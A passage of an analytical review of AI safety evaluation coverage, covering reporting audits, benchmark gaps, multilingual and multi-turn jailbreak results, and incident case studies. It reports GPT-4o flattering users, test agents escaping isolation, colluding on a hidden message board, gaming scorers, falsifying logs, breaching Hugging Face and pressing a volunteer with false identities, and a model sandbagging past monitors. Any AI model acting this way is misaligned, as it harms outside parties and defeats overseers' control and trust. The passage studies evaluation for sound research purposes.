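|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
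| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The overall score halved in three years, and even in the best year it stayed below 1, the score for a vague mention. Environmental reporting fell furthest. Some of the fall could come from a changing mix of developers, since many more companies were releasing models by 2024. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines across successive models from the same company. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Scores partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, when those for bias and sensitive content were the highest since early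 2023, but that quarter had only 11 models.

Companies' scores differ a great deal. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven impacts, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French developer Mistral 0.32. On environmental costs, Meta scored 2.75 while Anthropic and Mistral scored zero. Meta's score suggests that developers can report these costs if they want to.

The study's main comparison is between developers, who averaged 0.77, and outside evaluators, who averaged 2.64. (The release reports alone average about 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes developers' later reports.) The way sources were selected favours the outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found outside sources by searching for evaluations of each impact, so a paper on bias was included because it was about bias, while a developer's report was included because a model had been released. A specialist paper is likely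 to describe its one subject in more detail than a release report describes seven. An average as high as 2.64 also suggests that the study did not give outside papers zeros for impacts they never set out to examine. The scores are therefore good evidence that outside evaluators explain their tests better, but much weaker evidence that they have examined any particular model for all seven impacts. Outside evaluators also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models.

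To learn why developers report so little, the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only when they help product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. A third explanation was that bias gets some attention, but the company plays it down in the current political climate. Toxic content gets much more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company and its business customers, and corporate risk managers already know how to think about that kind of risk.

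Poor incentives explain only some of the gaps. Interviewees also described a shortage of staff and a lack of good tests for most social impacts. The ten interviewees can't represent the whole industry, and few developers outside Europe and North America agreed to talk. But the environmental scores fit what they said. Developers used to publish environmental figures and then largely stopped, so difficulty of measurement can't be the main explanation.

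### Why the findings seem to conflict

A developer might spend four months testing whether its new model could help someone make a virus, using private questions, laboratory specialists and a version of the model that never refuses. Its release report might then describe this work over thirty pages, give the model's MMLU score, and say in one sentence that the developer also checks for bias.

Prandi and colleagues' method would cover the MMLU questions and show that none concern self-replication. Reuel and colleagues' method would give the report a 1 for bias and would not count the thirty pages. Both results would be correct, but a reader who saw only one would misunderstand what the company had done.

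Reuel and colleagues also excluded reports by specialist evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because those reports deal with subjects like biosecurity that were not on the study's list. That was sensible for a study of social impacts, but it means the results don't show how outside testing as a whole divides between social harms and catastrophic ones.

Together, the two audits suggest that developers and a few specialists do most of the testing for catastrophic capabilities, while academics and other outsiders do most of the detailed testing for social harms. This split would matter less if each side could see the other's work. Outsiders with access to a model can measure its bias themselves, but only the developer knows how much electricity it used in training, how many people it hired to label data and what it paid them. Labour conditions came up in just 15 of the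 186 release reports, and outside research on them was almost absent too. This is probably the clearest gap in either audit, since outsiders can't fill it when developers don't publish the information.

Developers also test for somewhat more than their frameworks cover. One of Anthropic's system cards has separate sections on bias, child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders, none of which has a capability threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

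### Risks that nobody has listed

Both of these audits begin with a list, so neither could detect a risk that the list omits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, comes closer to addressing this problem. It sorts the benchmarks with a scheme from risk management, often called the Rumsfeld matrix, which classifies a risk by whether people have it in mind and whether they have evidence of how it comes about.

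| Class | Do evaluators have the risk in mind? | Is there evidence of how it comes about? | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | A fixed set of prompts that tests for stereotypes | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Yes | Only in part | A program that invents new ways round a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | Worse performance on data unlike the training data, which engineers understand well but safety testers rarely check | 5 |
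| Unknown unknowns | No | No | AI agents that start to follow one another like a herd, which nobody had predicted | 2 |

About 81% of the benchmarks are therefore fixed tests for familiar problems. Only five address "unknown knowns". This is perhaps the most frustrating gap, because researchers in other parts of machine learning have already documented these failures, including some that mainly affect vulnerable groups, and safety testers could borrow their methods.

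The number for unknown unknowns needs more careful interpretation. A danger is no longer unknown once somebody has written a question about it, so a benchmark can belong in this class only if its method is open enough to reveal surprises. Benchmarks mostly consist of fixed questions, so a low count was almost inevitable. Testers usually look for surprises through red-teaming and other open-ended work, which a review of benchmarks doesn't count. The review also gave every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many developers use it.

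Their classes don't reflect how severe a risk is, either. A fixed set of tasks on self-replication would count as a known known, and so would a test for rude language. If developers filled every gap that Prandi and colleagues identified, the proportion of known knowns would go up.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify the risks they don't cover. Just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels. A typical score is the share of answers that failed, so an insult counts as much as usable instructions for a weapon.

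Company policies have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria on risk identification cover whether a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm. The median score was 16%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 47%, so most could have done much better by adopting practices already in use. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

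These scores are for written commitments, and the raters judged whether a commitment was present, not whether it would work. A company may do more or less than it has committed to. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. Still, a near-zero score means that most companies had not publicly committed to any real search for new risks. The ratings cover frameworks as they stood in 2025. Several companies have since revised theirs, partly to follow the EU Code, which requires signatories to run some open-ended tests.

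### Agents

The same problem is more serious for AI agents, because they can delete files, send emails and spend money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* classifies 40 benchmarks under ten kinds of risk, including harmful tasks that a user requests, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, accidents with tools, and trouble between several agents. It argues that marking a category as covered often overstates how thoroughly it has been tested, and that most benchmarks concentrate on pressure from outside the agent, such as a malicious user, rather than on problems that start within it.

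The reviewers describe one risk that needs no attacker. An agent working on a long task eventually runs out of room for its history, so its software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything", the agent may stop following it. A ten-minute test would end before any history was summarised. A longer test might reveal the problem, but only if its designers had included an instruction that the summary could omit.

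The reviewers also tested twelve models on four benchmarks, covering harmful requests, hidden instructions and goal misalignment (breaking rules or ethical limits to hit a target), and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.10, while four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance (p = 0.94).

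A developer that reports running "an agent-safety benchmark" tells readers very little about coverage unless it names the benchmark. A company with four to choose from could honestly report whichever one put its model near the top. The four benchmarks measure different things, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them is wrong. A model could be good at refusing criminals and bad at spotting hidden instructions. With only four benchmarks and twelve models, the experiment could also have missed a weak agreement between the benchmarks.

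### Languages

All the counts so far treat a risk as covered if anyone has tested for it at all. But the tests may cover only a small part of the ways people use a model, and this gap is easiest to measure for language.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave the English originals and the translations to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and had another small model label the answers safe or unsafe. He then set aside 25 requests about copyright. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so a "safe" answer to those requests only meant that it lacked the skill.

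On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. Across the other five languages, 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe, ranging from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Gaikwad reports that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal (p = 0.0013).

That figure overstates the certainty, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests repeated five times. Comparing one language at a time avoids the problem. Five requests got an unsafe answer in Tagalog but not in English, and none showed the reverse. If language made no difference, the chance that all five unsafe answers would come from the Tagalog versions would be 1 in 32. For the eight in Swahili, it would be 1 in 256. The result for each language is therefore weaker than the pooled figure, but still hard to attribute to chance.

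Labelling errors are a bigger worry than luck. No speaker of the languages checked the answers, and a small safety model that has seen little Yoruba might label harmless text as unsafe. Six of the seven unsafe answers in Yoruba came from a group of just 25 requests. Gaikwad calls his experiment an existence proof and admits that it can't separate real failures from bad translation and faulty labels. It also involved only one small model. But he designed the test to run on a laptop in about two hours, so developers with far more money could easily repeat it on their own models and have native speakers check the results.

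*AfriGuard* (2026) offers some support from ten African languages. In most of them, models refused unsafe requests less often than they refused the English translations. The researchers' own refusal detector, which could read longer answers, found more refusals in the African languages than the standard detector did, but a similar gap between the languages remained. Some of the apparent danger therefore came from the standard detector missing refusals, and some probably came from the models.

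Gaikwad argues more broadly that more intensive automated attacks can't fix this. A program that searches for ways to make a model produce any of 100 listed harms may become extremely good at it, but its search won't reveal that the list reflects English-speaking developers' ideas of harm. Slang, local politics and religious references are also often lost in translation. He may underestimate how much a program could find if it were instructed to look for missing categories, but a person would still have to recognise the harms it found.

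### Conversations

Many safety tests stop after one message, although most people send more. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice based on the company's own experience. Anthropic uses "safety eval" to mean a propensity evaluation for harmful behaviour, including cases where the user means no harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. It points out that when developers call a model safer than the last one, they mean that it did better on tests, which are hard to build well.

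Anthropic identifies single-prompt tests as one of the main weaknesses of current evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who wants help with a romance scam and presents it as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless by itself, and the plan is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic's solution is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

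Refusal rates are another weak measure, according to Anthropic. A model that refused every question about suicide would get an excellent refusal score but fail to help people who needed it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying for its grants, therefore counts both needless refusals and harmful answers as failures.

This is sound advice rather than evidence, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people judge its models. Cisco, a technology company that studies AI security threats, has published results on the same question from attacks on 15 commercial models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Single prompts succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations succeeded 8% to 88% of the time.

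Single-prompt and multi-turn tests also ranked the models differently. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. For Anthropic's models, it rose from low single figures to between 11% and 16%. For Amazon's three Nova models it fell, and one that had a relatively high rate on single prompts had the lowest of all in conversation. Someone choosing a model by its single-prompt score could have picked a worse one for real conversations.

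Some increase is expected because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad answer to each message, and one bad answer fails the conversation, it fails about 10% of five-message conversations (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096) even if the attacker learns nothing along the way. But a rise from 18% to 73% over a few messages, or a fall like the Nova models', suggests that conversation also changes how a model behaves. Help Net Security reported these results in May 2026, and developers have since released newer models, so the rates matter less than the change in ranking.

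Even a simulated conversation doesn't show how a model's answers affect a real person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing relies too heavily on fixed benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, and call for uplift studies to become standard practice. The romance scam shows why this might matter. A tester can read the transcript and decide that the model should have refused at the fourth message, but only an uplift study would show whether the advice makes someone a more successful scammer than a search engine would.

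## Which AI failures did existing tests miss?

Counting the questions in benchmarks can't show which gaps in coverage matter. A gap may never hurt anyone, and a risk can still cause damage even when testers cover it. It helps to look at systems that went wrong during or after testing and ask, for each one, whether the harm was on the list of things to test for, whether anyone ran a test for it, whether anyone noticed a warning, and whether a broader suite would have caught the problem.

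### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites user reports that the model endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and insisted that another was a divine messenger.

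OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked useful alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed an effect that depended on the combination.

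The combined model then went through OpenAI's launch review. It generally did well on automated tests of its skills and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. No test in the review measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company was researching emotional reliance.

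Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model at length before launch said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and happy users, and chose to launch. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

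OpenAI had already ruled out sycophancy in its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, but none of its launch tests checked for it.

A broader test suite would probably have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but only if it included the right kind of test. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests that OpenAI could have used. Much of the research it describes looks at whether a model will agree with a false statement or a political opinion. A model could reject a user's wrong arithmetic and still encourage someone who has stopped taking their medicine. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update, but keeping it would probably not have helped, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change someone's mind, and the updated GPT-4o tended to reinforce what the user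 already thought.

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just started rewarding in training. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will score well on a test that counts them, regardless of how it earned them. The A/B test may seem the broadest test because real users can bring up any subject, but that breadth didn't solve this problem. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI needed a measure of harm that didn't depend on whether people enjoyed the conversation.

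### What OpenAI tested afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

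In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide. The first results compared two versions of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, on deliberately difficult conversations. Another language model graded the answers, and the score was the share that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | August version | October version |
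|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Signs of intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |

The August version did worst in the two categories that OpenAI had only just begun to measure this way. Its scores in the older categories, including several that the table leaves out, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.93. One would expect this gap if developers mostly improve what they measure. But the comparison is rough, because the new conversations may have been harder. The October scores may also overstate the model's performance, since OpenAI created the new tests for the same launch as the improved version.

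Before these results came out, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. That may well be true, but a model can give a quarter fewer poor responses and still fail most of the hard cases, so readers could not have predicted the 0.273 result from OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI added both new tests to its review before release, but only after a public failure. A worse score has not automatically blocked a release. GPT-5.1 Instant, a later model, scored slightly worse on both tests than the October version, and OpenAI released it and disclosed the decline. In September 2026, emotional reliance was also one of six categories in the company's tests for users under 18, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

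### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened another later that month. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

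The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 covered loss of control and malicious use, mainly help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It set no threshold for sexual images of real people, although the harm was already known. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, and xAI's own rules for users prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. The Verge also reported that August that Grok's video tool would produce nude images of a celebrity.

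A broader suite would almost certainly have caught this failure. A tester could have found it in a few minutes with a photograph and a plain request, without specialist knowledge or a laboratory. The framework doesn't mention such a test, but that doesn't prove nobody tried one. If nobody did, xAI's tests were missing a category. But if somebody did and the company launched the feature anyway, a longer list of tests would have made no difference.

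### Agents that reached outside the test

The next failures happened during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

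Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task but took part anyway, while others refused.

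These figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

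The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a second incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

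AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to see the models' full ability. Nothing escaped from the test environment, but this setup gave the agents the means to bother strangers. Testing a dangerous skill in depth therefore carries a risk that a quiz doesn't.

### Did the tests cover too little, or did containment fail?

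One explanation is that the tests measured skill and ignored conduct. ExploitGym tested whether an agent could retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's version did not check whether the agent had done so in the intended way, so an agent could have cheated and still received credit for hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company did not create a test of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure until after the incident.

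A simple test of this kind could have exposed the problem. OpenAI later ran a version that gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting but unrelated targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, went after those targets in 56% of the tests. At that rate, five runs would have a 98% chance of showing at least one attempt (1 − 0.44⁵ ≈ 0.98), so OpenAI could have found the problem on a small budget if it had had a reason to look for it.

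The test would also have had to run in the right setting. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The 56% attack rate and the hundredfold drop come from different tests, but if a rate of 56% fell to 0.56%, five runs would show no attacks about 97% of the time. A developer that tested conduct only on the finished product could have concluded that its agents were well behaved before they attacked someone during an internal evaluation.

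The other explanation is that containment failed, and gaps in test coverage had little to do with the breach. The EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's governance framework already listed loss of control as a risk. OpenAI had software to monitor agents' written reasoning and raise an alarm, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have protected Hugging Face even if OpenAI had never tested the agents' conduct. Conduct tests also need secure containment, because agents that escape the test environment could cause the harm themselves.

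As early as late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. More tests might have produced more evidence of what part of the company had already seen.

The containment explanation therefore fits OpenAI's case better, although a conduct test would have made the warning harder to overlook. AISI, by contrast, had chosen to leave the internet open. It says it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. A routine conduct test would have given it a reason to do so. The institute had also not told the agents to stay away from real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

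Both incidents involved tasks that agents couldn't complete, or thought they couldn't. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, mistakes in some instructions led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, though in other runs they overstepped even when they had what they needed. Broken tasks may be among the most useful in a suite for revealing how agents behave, but evaluators usually try to remove them because they distort the score.

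Testing would not have exposed this behaviour in every model either. At AISI, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and 43 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in only one of its 35 runs. If its true rate were 1 in 35, another 35 runs would have a 36% chance of showing nothing. The other five models had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of showing nothing in nine. Their clean records are therefore weak evidence of good conduct. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents used.

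Tests can also miss failures because of their timing. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that led the Hugging Face attack, so tests tied to a public launch would not have covered it. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment is no longer the important barrier. He expects a capable model with the wrong aims to do harm during training or internal tests. This weakens the common assumption behind evaluation programmes that the danger starts when customers get access.

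### A warning that worked

A few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's cyber tests worked as intended. Over several days in early August 2026, internal evaluations of a model called Astra showed a large jump in hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded from these results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. The company announced this the next day. It also paused some of the work and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

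The evidence for Astra's final rating shows what deeper testing can add. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't measure how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September and released it two days later, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

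This differs from the GPT-4o case. In April 2025 OpenAI launched because its numbers looked good, even though experts felt that something was wrong. In August 2026 it acted before it was sure, because it couldn't rule the danger out. Having a threshold in advance probably made that easier, though the recent attack on Hugging Face had also put the company on alert. Unlike the people who found GPT-4o slightly odd, the people testing Astra could connect their worry to a written level and to steps the company had already promised to take.

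The cyber tests gave a warning about Astra's skill, not its behaviour. Astra made no attempt on the forbidden targets in the new test. But OpenAI revised its account six days after release to stress that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI also found that, when testers instructed it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors detecting it. There is no sign that it did so in the cyber evaluations. If a future model did this without being told to, even a deep test of a well-chosen risk could miss what the model can do.

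### Sorting the failures

| Case | Was the harm on a list? | Did anyone test for it? | Did anyone notice a warning? | Would a broader suite have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | In the rules for behaviour, but not in the launch tests | No | Yes, and OpenAI overruled it | Probably, if it included emotional conversations |
| Grok, winter 2025–26 | In the rules for users, but not in the risk framework | Not publicly known | Yes, in the press | Almost certainly |
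| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, as loss of control | Not in these evaluations | Yes, but it did not reach the right people | Probably, if it tested agents without the product's safeguards |
| AISI, July 2026 | Not in this evaluation | No | Not before the security alert | Probably for Mythos 5, less surely for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and OpenAI acted on it | The focused tests were enough |

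A missing test category contributed to the GPT-4o and AISI failures and is the most likely explanation for the Grok failure. Longer lists of test categories are not a complete answer, because OpenAI had evidence of trouble before both of its failures. It considered the evidence about GPT-4o but made a decision that went against it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the people who had the evidence couldn't act on it. Adding a category might still have helped in both cases, mainly by requiring someone to record a result and someone else to respond to it.

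Shallow testing is harder to separate from the other causes, because none of these cases is purely one of a developer testing for the right harm and stopping too soon. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's behaviour and found no problems, but says its tests were neither broad nor deep enough.

Even so, such cases may not be rare. The public learned about GPT-4o because users posted their conversations, and about Grok because the pictures were public. The agents set off security alarms, and the organisations involved chose to publish. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice in Swahili produces no striking screenshot and sets off no alarm. Even the well-known agent incidents are a small selection. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

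This kind of selection can make one cause of failure look much more common than it is. Suppose that 100 failures occur, half because nobody tested for the harm and half because the tests were too shallow. If the public hears about 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, it will know of 20 failures from missing categories and five from shallow tests. Missing categories will then seem to cause 80% of failures, when they cause half. Testing's successes are just as hard to count, because a developer that finds and fixes a fault before launch has little reason to tell anyone.

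## Can a few tests predict results in areas that were not tested?

A missing test matters less if other tests predict its result. Someone who knows a pupil's marks in mathematics and physics can guess the chemistry mark fairly well. If AI models' results in different areas are related in a similar way, an evaluator could run five tests properly and estimate the rest.

### One ability behind many scores

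In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability behind all of them. Applied to AI models, the idea is that every score has a shared part and a part specific to the domain:

score = λ · g + s

In this equation, g is the model's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and s is everything else, including skill at that particular subject and luck. If scores and g are both measured in standard deviations, λ is also the correlation between the test and general ability. If s is unrelated between two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

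Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) recounts the early studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to describe the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. A year later, Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models on twelve tests, found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, and identified a general factor that was stronger in larger models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

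Studies from 2026 found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu found that the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by twelve benchmarks. But both used scores from the same leaderboard, run by Artificial Analysis, so the results are closer to one finding than two.

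Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed this shared dimension and found a second, weaker one that was only borderline significant. The second dimension separated models that are good at acting as agents from those that are good at vision and maths, and Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on it.

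That small second dimension matters because it may help us choose between two explanations for the large first one. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or the abilities may be separate and developers may work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations, and takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent one. Both would produce almost the same benchmark data, but they imply different results in an area that no developer has worked on. If the contingent explanation is right, there is little reason to expect a model's score there to follow its general ability.

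### How accurate are the predictions?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They hid some of the known scores and tested how well a program could predict them. The predictions were most accurate when the program described each model with two numbers, roughly its general capability and its leaning towards certain subjects.

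Five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, expert knowledge and programming, could reconstruct a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Using only cheap benchmarks raised the error to just 4.55. But the researchers chose the five using the same data on which they measured the error, so the 3.93 figure doesn't show how well those benchmarks would work on other data.

A harder test predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using data on other models only if they already existed when the new one came out. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score for the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate the error in predicting unknown scores, because the known scores are counted as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 published scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are zero, and about three quarters of the actual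 predictions are worse than the reported median. The median also doesn't show occasional large errors, which safety testers most need to know about.

Zhu tried something similar with four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work. He removed one at a time and predicted a model's score on it from the model's average score on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. Replacing it with three separate factors raised that to 81%. Release date and scale alone explained 46%.

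However, when Zhu removed one benchmark on professional work, the other eleven still included the remaining three. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator can skip one test in an area that other tests cover, but a coverage gap is usually a whole area with no tests. Zhu points out that removing all four together would have been a sharper test, which he did not run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results have a similar limit, since most of their data concerns maths, coding, agents and general knowledge. Nobody can estimate how well an area follows the general factor until someone has tested a reasonable number of models in it.

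### Why close rivals are hard to rank

Epoch AI reports that its index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it. That is a little generous, because each benchmark helps to determine the index, but Zhu's 0.88 suggests it is not far off. (Epoch AI's figure compares rankings, and the formulas below are for ordinary correlations, so the results are approximate.)

With a correlation of 0.9, the index explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance in a domain. The unexplained spread is √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 of the domain's standard deviation. If scores in the domain have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions will typically be off by six or seven points.

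Now suppose an evaluator is interested only in the most advanced models, and that their spread on the index is 30% of the spread among all models. The index now accounts for only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of a standard deviation in the domain, but the unexplained part is still 0.44. The total spread is √(0.27² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.51, so the correlation falls to 0.27 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.53. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the general formula is

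r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where ρ is the correlation among all models, u is the restricted group's spread on the index divided by the full spread, and r is the correlation within the restricted group.

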